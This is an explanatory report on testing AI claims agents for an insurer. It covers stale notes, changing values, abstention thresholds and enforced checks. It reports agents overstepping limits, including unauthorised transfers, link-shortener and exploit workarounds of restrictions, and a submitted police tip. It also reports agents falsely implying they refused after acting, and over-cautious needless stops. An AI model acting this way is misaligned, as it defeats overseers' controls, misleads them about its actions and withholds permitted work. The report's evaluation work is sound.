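| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 66 | 30 | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 62 | 38 | 29% |

On the first task after a change, the three strongest models scored 28 to 35 points below their averages, but still much higher than they usually did without notes. Outdated notes were therefore probably better than none, which makes sense because each change left most of the workplace as it was.

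The averages barely reflect these drops because there were only 26 changes in 352 tasks, so about 7% of tasks came immediately after a change. Even if Gemini 4 Argon had scored zero on all of those tasks, its average would have been about 78, the same as GPT-6 Astra's actual average.

Unfinished tasks lose points too, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of the agent's decisions were wrong. In two of the workplaces, Huang and colleagues traced what happened to individual requests, leaving out the first task after each change. The agent completed 95% of requests when its notes contained everything the request needed, and 71% when they didn't. Most of that gap came from requests for which the agent never submitted anything. The insurer needs to separate unfinished claims from wrong decisions, because an unfinished claim costs far less.

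The limited budget also makes the test harder than some real jobs, where the agent can look up every fact that could change before each decision.

### How quickly agents recover

Some tasks are harder than others, so Huang and colleagues also measured how much the notes helped by subtracting the score without notes from the score with them. This advantage shrank by 40 points when different trains or film showings replaced the original ones, by 36 points when records moved or got new identifiers, and by 37 points when a job required a different tool or sequence of tools.

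The kinds of change differed more in how well agents recovered than in how much damage they did at first. By the fourth affected task, agents had regained almost all of their advantage after records moved, but they were still 9 points short after a change of tools. Perhaps an agent can fix an old address with a single correction but has to learn several steps for a new procedure. The comparison is rough, because the different kinds of change took place in different workplaces and only two of the 26 were purely changes of tools.

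Agents were better at keeping correct notes than at replacing outdated ones. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been right before a change. The notes contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The agents kept about 90% of the information that was still true.

Agents that saw new information didn't always record it or keep it in their notes. In a simulated file store, agents came across 118 replacement addresses within four tasks of a change. They usually recorded them correctly the first time, but by the end of those four tasks, 14 correct entries had disappeared and another 12 had never been recorded. One model wrote the new addresses in one part of its notes and left the old ones in another.

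The insurer can expect this kind of recovery only if its agent carries notes from one claim to the next. If the agent starts every claim afresh, each affected claim is like the first one. The same is true if several copies work at once without sharing notes, or if staff must approve every new note. If a change affects 200 claims in a five-day week and staff take two days to approve a correction, the agent will decide about 80 claims with outdated notes. The score on the first affected task is therefore a better guide for this insurer than the score on the fourth.

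Notes from earlier work can even make an agent perform worse. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built many versions of a simulated online shop by adding, reorganising and withdrawing tools. Most of the agents given a record of work in an earlier version made fewer tool calls, but they completed no more of their work and often less.

Four of the five models tested did worse when tools were withdrawn. GPT-5's success rate fell from 56% to 45%, while its tool calls rose from about 8 to 21 per task, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. These are older models, and newer ones may stop retrying sooner. This kind of failure is easy to detect, since the insurer can count its agent's tool calls.

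### A value that changes after the agent reads it

An agent can also be caught out within a single task. In the simulated workplace of Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, the agent reads a value, the value changes, and the agent then has to act. They tested this on two tasks. In one, the agent books a clinic session whose location changes after the agent has seen it. In the other, it approves an insurance claim after the policy limit has changed. The correct payment is

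min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit)

For example, if a customer claims $480 with a $50 deductible and a $400 limit, the right payment is $400. If the limit falls to $300 while the agent is reading the receipts, the right payment is $300.

The researchers showed the agent either nothing extra or the current value just before its final decision. In the clinic task, they also tried a reminder to check, with a link to the original page. The agent could go back to that page in every version.

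| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claims, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claims, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

The reminder had little effect in the clinic task, where the agent followed the link in only one of 16 attempts. But in the insurance task, Claude Opus 5 re-read the policy every time without a reminder.

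The instructions may explain part of this difference, because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions had no similar wording. The model seems to matter too. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same insurance instructions but, with nothing extra on the screen, re-read the policy in only one of ten claims. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the study can't show how much the wording contributed.

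The samples are small, with one attempt per claim or booking under each condition. The benefit of showing the clinic's new location is still too large to plausibly be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement is convincing by itself but not significant after correcting for all 12 comparisons in the study, and Gemini's could be due to chance. Kadu and colleagues also didn't test people, and a receptionist who looked up a location two minutes ago might not look again either.

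The insurer's simplest protection is to show the current limit on the approval screen, though it would be better to have an ordinary program apply the formula. The number of claims at risk depends on how long each one stays open. If the agent decides 25 claims an hour and takes ten minutes over each, only about four will be in progress when a limit changes. A claim that waits a week for a customer's receipt is much more likely to be open when the limit changes, so the agent should start again from the current terms when the receipt arrives.

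### Changes of form and changes of rule

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, seem to contradict these results. They tested 15 models on 165 general tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. In one test the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. In another they changed the names of the tools' inputs and the format of their data. They measured robustness as

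min(accuracy with the disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. Most models scored close to 1 in both tests. Oddly, rewording the user's instructions without changing their meaning caused some models more trouble than broken tools did.

The results are compatible because Rabanser and colleagues changed the form of the information but not the rules. If an airline starts writing "5 December" instead of "12/05", it still owes a customer the same amount for a flight that was five hours late. When a tool fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but it gets no such message when it applies an outdated limit.

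That can't be the whole explanation, because moving records to new addresses is also a change of form, and it reduced agents' advantage in ReScopeBench by 36 points. Those agents were relying on notes about the old addresses, while the agents in Rabanser's study had no notes from earlier tasks that could go out of date. Agents seem to have trouble when they rely on a remembered fact that is no longer true, whether it is a rule or an address.

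Results on another benchmark, ToolMaze, show how much an error message can help. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DynaWeave* that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 70% of ToolMaze tasks when every tool worked, and on 67% when a tool failed temporarily with an error message. Success fell to 17% when a tool temporarily returned corrupted data without a message, and to 14% when the corruption was permanent. Even with an error message, the agent succeeded only 27% of the time when the failure was permanent and it had to find another way to do the job.

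Agents can struggle even with changes that arrive as ordinary messages. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone where events continue while the agent works. In one task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of tasks that only required finding information but on 40% of those that required adapting to events. Yang and colleagues report that the newer GPT-5.5 scores 96% and 55%, respectively.

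Gaia2 also includes tasks with deadlines, on which GPT-5 scored zero at its highest reasoning setting. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting its thinking time, it scored 34%, so slowness was a large part of the problem. An insurer with days to decide a claim needn't worry about this delay, but an agent that trades or dispatches ambulances might reason well and still act too late.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

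Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after each task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers in two ways. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. To measure it, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) · |*y* − *c*|

where *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number, *y* is the group's success rate and *c* is its average stated confidence. If an agent is 90% confident about every claim and gets 90% of them right, it scores a perfect 1.

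That agent's confidence would still be useless for deciding which claims a person should check, because it is the same for right and wrong decisions. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score about half.

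Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. An insurer can therefore rely more than before on an agent's estimate of how many of its decisions are right, but not necessarily on its ability to identify the wrong ones. Other benchmarks directly test whether agents decline to act when they should.

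None of the disturbances in this study changed the rules. If an agent correctly applies last month's limit, there is no obvious reason for its confidence to drop, so the insurer should also record the agent's stated confidence when testing changes. If it stays at 95% on claims that the agent gets wrong half the time, the insurer can't use it as a warning.

### Will better models make stability irrelevant?

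Agents are improving so fast that an organisation might reasonably ask whether this testing will matter for long. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, the length of task that AI can complete in METR's tests was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If an agent can do work that takes a skilled person days, it should easily be able to check whether a limit has changed.

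On the insurance claims in EnvOS, Claude Opus 5 re-read the policy without a reminder, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 usually didn't. Training on changes helps. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,095 examples of an agent completing tasks that changed partway through. On a travel-planning test in which prices and tools change, the smallest model went from completing 3% of tasks to 70%.

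But scores don't necessarily drop less for better models. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average score in ReScopeBench rose by 11 points and the score on the first affected task by 12, so the gap between the two scores narrowed only from 36 points to 35. Yang and colleagues also report that their trained models still struggled when a tool returned wrong data without an error message.

The fastest progress may also be in other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can train models on the results. Feedback is much slower when a claim turns out to be fraudulent eight weeks later.

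In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that better models alone won't be enough for long tasks, and that agents also need better planning, memory and control while they work. They studied more than 3,100 attempts by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models. In one example, someone renames a database's columns and the agent keeps writing queries for the old layout, some of which return wrong results without an error. Better models have since been released, so the study is more useful for describing a recurring weakness than for predicting how long it will last.

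The objection seems strongest for changes that an agent could discover. Every task in ReScopeBench could be solved within the budget, so a good enough agent could score close to 100 even immediately after a change, and models may soon be that good. The objection is weaker when the agent can't get the information it needs. If the flight-data supplier quietly changes what its figures measure, a more intelligent agent might become suspicious, but it still wouldn't have the missing data. The insurer would have to provide a second source.

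Fast progress also gives the insurer a reason to save its test and repeat it with each new model. A condition that staff must handle this year might be safe to hand to an agent next year, and repeating the test would show this without risking any customer's money.

### Running a test of one's own

An organisation can start by testing the agent on past changes. The insurer's table of dependencies lists 17 changes in two years, excluding hotel limits and forgeries. For each change, staff could pick five claims where it altered the right decision and five from the same weeks where it didn't. Reviewing all 170 claims at $8 each would cost $1,360.

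The second group is meant to catch side effects. In *Agent Skills Under Change*, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026) likewise pair each change with tasks it affects and tasks it should leave alone, because an update that fixes one task can break another. In one of their trials, a model rewrote its stored instructions and introduced an error that lasted for eight of the 16 steps. The error also got into the backup that the researchers had meant to use to undo bad updates.

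For a replay to be fair, the agent must see only what was available at the time. The insurer should restore the terms, limits and flight records from that day, without later corrections. It should also disguise well-known events, such as a famous airline's collapse, because the model may have learned about them during training. An experienced employee should decide the right answers again, because the original decisions from the week after a revision may be wrong.

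Next, the agent can work in shadow, deciding live claims alongside staff while only the staff's decisions take effect. The insurer could start three weeks before a revision and finish three weeks after it. Staff would still review every claim, so the trial would delay the expected savings by six weeks, or $48,000. Someone who knows the new terms well should decide who is right when the agent and staff disagree, and also check a random sample of the claims on which they agree, in case both made the same mistake.

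Shadow running is more realistic than a simulation because it uses real claims, but it tests the agent only on changes that happen during the run. It also can't show how customers would respond to the agent's decisions, because they never see them.

The insurer can test rarer changes by injecting them into a copy of its systems. Yang and colleagues distinguish "loud" changes, which the agent is told about, "partial" ones, which it learns only part of, and "silent" ones, which it has to discover. Testing the same change in all three ways shows how much a warning helps. If the agent handles a new baggage limit well after a loud change but badly after a silent one, the insurer should focus on telling the agent about changes. If it does badly after both, a warning won't be enough, and staff should decide those claims until somebody fixes the problem.

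The insurer should make some changes before the agent opens a claim and others after the agent has read the relevant value. The test should also include changes of form, such as a renamed field, and some claims with no change. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by sending every claim to staff.

The test itself needs checking. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own system, seven of them only after the faulty code had scored some attempts. For each injected change, the insurer should confirm that the change happened at the right moment, that the agent could still complete the claim, and that the scoring program rejects the old answer and accepts the new one.

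Then the insurer should score the first affected claims separately, and count wrong decisions apart from escalations. If staff make mistakes on 5% of claims just after a revision, the agent is cheaper as long as its error rate on the same claims is below 9%. If the agent makes no more than two mistakes in 70 affected claims, and the mistakes are independent, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 9%.

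Mistakes caused by the same change aren't independent, so it is better to test five claims from each of 14 changes than 70 claims from one, and to report how many changes the agent handled as well as how many claims. Staff should also restore the agent's old notes before each claim. Otherwise only the first of the five will test how it responds to a change it hasn't seen.

An overall average error rate wouldn't show most of what the insurer needs to know. Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of claims wrong. In the first week after a revision, 400 of the claims that arrive are affected by it, and the agent gets half of those wrong. Somebody fixes the problem by the second week.

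| Claims in the quarter | Number | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, affected by the revision | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| First week, unaffected | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Other 12 weeks | 12,000 | 240 | 2% |
| Whole quarter | 13,000 | 452 | 3.5% |

The agent saves money overall, because its quarterly error rate of 3.5% is well below the 6% at which staff normally become cheaper. But an insurer that checked only the quarterly rate could miss that 3% of the claims produce 44% of the mistakes, at a cost of $40,000. Staff could decide those 400 claims for $7,200, including the cost of their own errors, so sending them to staff for one week would save the insurer almost $33,000 at each such revision.

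This works for a revision because the insurer knows the date and can usually tell which claims the new wording affects. After a silent change, nobody knows which 400 claims to send to staff. If the agent fails the silent version of a test, the insurer should arrange for a warning or a second source of information before letting the agent decide those claims alone.

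## Setting the rule for when the agent should stop and ask

Even an agent that does well in these tests will get some claims it shouldn't decide alone. It can refuse to act, ask the customer for more information or pass the claim to staff. Researchers call all of these abstention. The insurer needs a rule for when the benefits of abstaining outweigh the drawbacks, and some reason to believe the agent will follow it.

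### The threshold for a single claim

In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out such a rule for machines that read printed characters and could leave an unclear one to a person. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision on a claim is wrong, *c* the cost of a wrong decision and *r* the cost of a review. If the agent decides the claim, the expected cost is *pc*. If a reviewer who never errs decides it, the cost is *r*. The agent should therefore escalate the claim when *pc* > *r*, which is the same as

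*p* > *r*/*c*

For the insurer, the threshold is 8/200, or 4%. Reviewers' own mistakes raise it, as in the earlier comparison between the agent and staff. If reviewers err 1% of the time, the threshold is 5%.

That comparison was for the average claim, but Chow's rule applies to each claim separately. An agent that gets 2% of all claims wrong is well worth using, yet it may have a 30% chance of being wrong about one claim against a bankrupt airline. Letting the agent decide that claim would cost $60 on average, while a review would cost $10, including the cost of reviewers' mistakes.

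The threshold should also depend on how much a mistake would cost. If a mistake about a lost umbrella costs $50, the agent can decide the claim alone when its chance of error is at most 16%, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. If a mistake about a week of hotel bills costs $800, the threshold falls to 1%. By the rule of three, the insurer would need to audit about 300 such claims and find no errors to show that the agent meets this threshold, so sending all of them to staff may be simpler.

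Asking the customer sometimes costs less than either deciding at once or sending the claim for review. Suppose a wrong decision costs $200, a review costs $10, and handling an extra message costs $2. If the agent has a 12% chance of misjudging a claim without a receipt and a 3% chance with one, deciding without the receipt costs $24 on average, while asking for it first costs $8.

All of this requires a good estimate of *p*, which the agent's stated confidence may not provide. If the agent was 97% confident about 200 audited claims and got 20 of them wrong, the insurer should treat that level of confidence as a 10% chance of error. The groups of claims with the lowest stated confidence are the hardest to check this way. A group that makes up 5% of claims will appear in only about 32 of the 650 audits between revisions. If the agent got three of those 32 wrong, its true error rate for the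 group could be anywhere from 2% to 25%, a range too wide to show whether the rate exceeds 5%.

The insurer can get more evidence by having the agent record what it would have decided on each claim it escalates. Staff decide those claims anyway, so the insurer can compare the two answers. Staff shouldn't see the agent's answer before they decide, or they may simply agree with it.

### How much escalation helps

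Statisticians call this approach selective prediction. A system answers only the cases it is confident about. The share it answers is its coverage, and a curve shows how its error rate changes with coverage. Suppose the insurer's agent would get 20 of 1,000 claims wrong if it decided them all. The insurer ranks the claims by the agent's confidence and sends those with the lowest confidence scores to reviewers who err 1% of the time.

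| Claims the agent decides | Wrong decisions by the agent | Error rate among them | Weekly cost, including reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% | $5,200 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.5% | $2,800 |
| 920 | 7 | 0.8% | $2,200 |
| 970 | 12 | 1.2% | $2,700 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | $4,000 |

Escalating 80 claims is the cheapest of these choices. The 50 of those claims just below the cut-off have an error rate of 10%, twice the threshold, so they are worth reviewing. The next 120 claims have an error rate of only 2.5%, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves.

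The saving comes entirely from discrimination, the agent's ability to be less confident about the claims it gets wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the 80 escalated claims would have the same 2% error rate as the rest. Reviewing them would cost $800 and prevent $320 of errors, so escalating nothing would be cheaper for the insurer.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that selective prediction, which was developed for single answers, doesn't transfer directly to agents. An agent's uncertainty builds up over several steps, some of which can't be reversed. If a claim takes ten steps and each step carries an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the whole claim has a 9.6% chance of going wrong. Every step would fall below a 5% risk threshold, but the whole claim would exceed it and should go to staff. The agent therefore needs to estimate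 the risk for the whole claim before it pays anyone.

A fixed threshold also assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of claim. Methods known as learning to defer avoid that assumption by training a model on cases that both a machine and a person decided, together with the right answers, to predict which of the two to trust with a new case. Suppose the agent misjudges 7% of claims with Portuguese receipts, and staff, who can't read Portuguese, misjudge 9%. A 5% threshold would send these claims to staff at an average cost of $26 each, compared with $14 if the agent decided them. If the agent also misjudges 7% of suspicious airline letters but experienced staff misjudge only 1%, the letters should go to staff. A shadow run produces suitable training data, but both the agent and the staff may make different mistakes after the terms are revised.

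### A guarantee that depends on stability

Conformal methods seem to offer something stronger, an escalation rule with a guaranteed error rate. The insurer would start with *n* audited claims and look up how much probability the agent gave to the decision that turned out to be right. It then ranks the claims from the highest such probability to the lowest and finds the one in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

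where α is the error rate it will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 650 audits and α = 1%, *k* is 645. Suppose the agent gave the right decision a probability of 20% in the 645th claim. For each new claim, the insurer then keeps every decision to which the agent gives at least 20%. If the agent gives 90% to paying and 10% to refusing, only paying remains and the agent pays. If it gives 70% and 30%, both remain and the claim goes to staff.

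The method guarantees that the right decision will be among those kept at least 99% of the time. Cases where the agent acts alone and is wrong will therefore make up at most 1% of all claims, on average. The method's main advantage is that this holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated.

The 1% is a share of all claims, including those that go to staff. If half the claims go to staff, up to 2% of the agent's own decisions could be wrong. The 1% is also an average over all types of claim, so the agent could get every claim wrong in a type that makes up 0.5% of the total.

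A more serious limitation is that the new claims have to resemble the audited ones, which is the same assumption that conformal test martingales check. Suppose the hotel limit falls on Monday and the agent keeps applying the old one to 60 affected claims. It assigns a 98% probability to paying each of them, so the rule lets it act alone, and it gets all 60 wrong. That is 6% of the week's claims, six times the guaranteed maximum. The guarantee fails when the insurer most needs it, because the change that causes the errors also makes the new claims unlike the audited ones.

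Some versions relax the assumption. If ski injuries rise from 2% to 6% of claims, the insurer can give the audited ski injuries about three times as much weight. This corrects for input drift if the audits include enough ski injuries, but not for rule drift, because the answers recorded for the old claims are now wrong. Other versions make the rule stricter each time a mistake is found. They will eventually respond to the new hotel limit, but 50 random audits would find only about three of the 60 wrong decisions in the first week.

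Chow's rule and learning to defer have the same weakness because they also estimate errors from past cases. The insurer therefore also needs the agent to stop for reasons that don't depend on its confidence, such as a missing document or a limit that differs from the policy team's current figure.

### Whether agents stop when they should

Such reasons help only if the agent acts on them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single detail in the instructions, data or tools that makes it wrong to carry out.

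Eight kinds of detail, or triggers, can prompt an agent to stop and ask. The agent can notice five before it starts work: missing information, an ambiguous request, conflicting constraints, unusually high stakes, or a missing tool. The other three appear only during the work, when a tool fails, evidence conflicts, or the agent discovers a new danger.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both halves correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If a task involves changing something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action. A language model also judges whether the agent clearly refused, asked a question or reported the problem in its final message. The researchers tested 17 models, including these five.

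| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

The best score was 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. The top two models are effectively tied, but at the insurer, Gemini 3.1 Pro would complete more of the ordinary claims and Claude Opus 4.7 would stop at more of the problematic ones.

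The average score was 67% when a necessary tool was missing but only 28% when evidence conflicted. Conflicting evidence is the trigger most like a change that has reached only some of the insurer's systems, such as when the terms set a baggage limit of $300 but a help page still lists $400. Missing information would be easier to handle, because a program can detect an empty field.

Lack of information explains only some of the failures. Among failures where the trigger appeared during the work, the agent had seen the trigger in a tool's output in 74% and never came across it in another 23%. Agents were also no more likely to stop when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

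In the most worrying failures, an agent did something irreversible before recognising the problem. When asked to cancel a flight and book another under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight first and mentioned the contradiction afterwards. In 2.6% of runs where agents should have stopped, the agent took the critical action and then said or implied that it had refused. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the relevant runs that involved changing something. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent did nothing and didn't explain why. At the insurer, a claim left like this could sit untouched for weeks, so a program should pass any undecided claim to staff after a set time.

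Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to stop is largely independent of general ability. Within a model, success on one half of a pair was slightly negatively correlated with success on the other half (−0.10 on average). Newer models in the GPT-5 series acted correctly more often than the original GPT-5 but stopped correctly less often.

Their further analysis gives a more hopeful picture. It separates an agent's eagerness to act from its ability to tell the two halves apart, which it measures as

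*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is how often the agent stops when it should, *F* is how often it stops when it shouldn't, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. An agent that can't tell the halves apart scores zero. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, had the lowest score, 0.99. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.06, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.78, up from 1.37 for GPT-5.4, even though it was more inclined to act. Better models therefore probably recognise more of the cases where they should stop, but some developers have also made them more inclined to carry on.

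The study reports no results for people, and some of the answers it counts as correct are debatable. In one task, location records put a user in two places 7 km apart within ten minutes. The researchers treated this as impossible for a pedestrian and failed models that suggested the person was travelling. However, independent reviewers checked a sample of 100 pairs and found at least 94 well designed.

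The tests also predate Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models, so current agents may do better. Only the agent's own actions change the simulated environments while it works, so the study can't show whether an agent would notice that a limit had changed after it read the policy, which EnvOS tested.

### Guessing by newer models

A simpler test provides some evidence about newer models. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

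These rates cover only the questions a model can't answer, so they aren't overall error rates. A model that can't answer 10% of questions and guesses on 59% of those is wrong 5.9% of the time. One that can't answer 60% and guesses on 11% of those is wrong 6.6% of the time. But for two agents with equal knowledge, the guessing rate makes a large difference. Suppose neither knows the right decision on 50 of the insurer's claims. The one that guesses on 59% of them makes about 30 mistakes, and the total cost, including reviews of the other claims, is about $6,000 a week. The one that guesses on 4% makes two mistakes, and the total is about $800.

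The insurer shouldn't choose a model on these figures alone, because answering factual questions is different from working with tools, and an agent that can look something up has less need to guess. But the rates range from 4% to 59% among models released within months of each other, which suggests that capable models don't inevitably guess.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame the way developers train and test agents. Raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers. Many tests grade only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked it. An insurer that judges its agent by the share of claims it completes would create the same incentive to guess. Subtracting $200 from the agent's score for each wrong decision and $8 for each escalation would match the insurer's actual costs.

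### Stopping too often

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be more careful. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction telling three of their models to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. Gemini 3 Flash's score for getting both halves right rose from 40% to 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 37% to 58%. The score for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already fairly cautious, fell from 59% to 51%. It stopped in 93% of the cases where it should have, up from 79%, but it also stopped needlessly on 41% of proper tasks, up from 19%.

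The score gives equal weight to the two halves of each pair, so a trade that looks bad on the score may not be bad for the insurer. Most of the insurer's claims are ordinary, and a wrong decision costs as much as 25 needless reviews. The table applies Claude Opus 4.7's rates to 1,000 claims, assuming that every missed problem leads to a wrong decision and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Claims at which the agent should stop | Instructions | Problems missed | Needless reviews | Weekly cost |
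|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Normal | 4 | 184 | $2,440 |
| 20 | Strict | 1 | 399 | $3,620 |
| 80 | Normal | 17 | 173 | $5,250 |
| 80 | Strict | 6 | 374 | $4,730 |

The strict instruction saves more money than it costs if the agent should stop at more than about 6% of claims. The insurer would waste money on it in a quiet month, but it might be worthwhile just after a revision, provided that staff have time for the extra reviews. The rates on real claims will differ, so the insurer should measure both kinds of mistake in its own tests.

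Needless stops also make customers with simple claims wait longer, and staff may grow passive if they find nothing wrong with most of the claims they receive. The table leaves out both effects.

### Instructions or enforced checks

The alternative to an instruction is a program that blocks the agent's action until certain conditions hold. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two in 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and computer servers. In 120 of them, the agent needed to pause because it lacked information (a user asks it to give Sarah a bonus, but the company employs two Sarahs), could not confirm something (such as whether a server had restarted), or lacked approval for a large payment. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything necessary, including explicit approval.

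They tested seven models in three ways. The first had no policy on pausing, and its instructions included "Do not delay." The second had instructions to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive actions. The third added a program between the agent and its tools. The program checked for missing fields and re-read the state of the system, and a separate AI model judged whether the user had approved the action. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many of the 120 premature actions the system stopped, and the second is how many of the 24 proper requests it completed without needless delay.

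| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 and 19 | 100 and 1 | 108 and 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 and 7 | 91 and 2 | 108 and 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 and 11 | 98 and 15 | 109 and 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 and 22 | 76 and 20 | 105 and 18 |

Instructions alone made every model safer, but their side effects were hard to predict. GPT-4o had completed 19 of the 24 proper requests, but with the instructions it completed only one, because it kept asking for approval the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than before. Enforced checks gave more consistent results, stopping 105 to 109 premature actions for each of the seven models. They still left 2 to 6 of the 24 proper requests unfinished, and for Llama 3.1 8B the number unfinished rose from 2 to 6 with the checks.

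The comparison favours the checks in a few ways. Unlike the agents with instructions alone, the agents with checks were also told not to ask again once the user had approved an action, which might account for much of GPT-4o's recovery. The 24 proper requests are apparently paraphrases of only four originals, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate cases would. The researchers also designed the checks for the same three problems that are in the scenarios. However, they write that in some of the checks' apparent failures to stop an action, the agent had refused by itself before reaching a tool, so the checks may be safer than they appear in the table.

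Despite these reservations, enforced checks seem better for any condition a program can test. In the EnvOS clinic task, a reminder to look again had almost no effect, whereas a program always compares the current limit with the one the agent used. The insurer can write such a check for most of its operating envelope. It can also borrow the idea of naming what is missing at each pause and tying the pause to a specific next step, so staff don't have to work out why a claim has reached them.

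| Reason to stop | How the insurer detects it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt or booking number is missing | A program checks the claim form | The agent asks the customer for that item |
| The agent used an old limit or old terms | A program compares them with the policy team's copy | The agent starts the claim again with the current version |
| The flight record and the airline's letter disagree | A program compares the dates and delays | The agent makes one more lookup, then passes the claim to staff |
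| The claim is above $500 or falls outside the envelope in another way | A program checks the amount, language and airline | Staff decide |
| The chance of error is above 5% | Past audits of claims with similar confidence | Staff decide |

The first four checks would work on the day a condition changed, as long as their information was current. The last relies on old audits, so it may take weeks to reflect the change. None of them would catch a new kind of forgery that looked genuine to both the program and the agent, so the insurer still needs random audits. If many claims fail the checks on the same day, the problem probably affects the whole task, and escalating claims one at a time is no longer enough.

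### Agents that work around restrictions

An enforced check can fail if the agent finds a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such behaviour on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool, and it reached data that required an access token or a fee. It also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the form was an invented tip to the police.

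In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic writes that the cases it has found had minimal impact, and it's impossible to tell from a list of incidents how often an agent behaves this way without knowing how many tasks it did. But these failures differ from overconfidence. An agent that looks for a way past a limit has already noticed it, so better calibration wouldn't make it stop. Persistence is also useful in ordinary work, such as finding a delay figure after an airline redesigns its website, and an agent may not distinguish a broken page from a deliberate barrier.

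Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their simulations. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In three other runs, each with a different model, the model tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

Anthropic responded to its own cases by cutting off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo. The insurer can restrict access more narrowly. The payment system should accept instructions only from the program that runs the checks, and the agent should have no password or other tool that reaches the payment system directly. When a check blocks a payment, the message to the agent should say that the block is deliberate and name the permitted next step. Before it starts work, staff should also block some valid claims on purpose to see whether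 the agent asks for help or splits a $700 payment into two of $350.

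## How an agent could tell that its whole task has become too volatile

The insurer's rules for stopping apply to one claim at a time. A smudged receipt makes one claim doubtful until the customer sends a clearer copy. A change in the task also affects future claims. If the flight-data supplier has started measuring delays at departure instead of arrival, the agent could still misjudge later claims after passing today's to staff.

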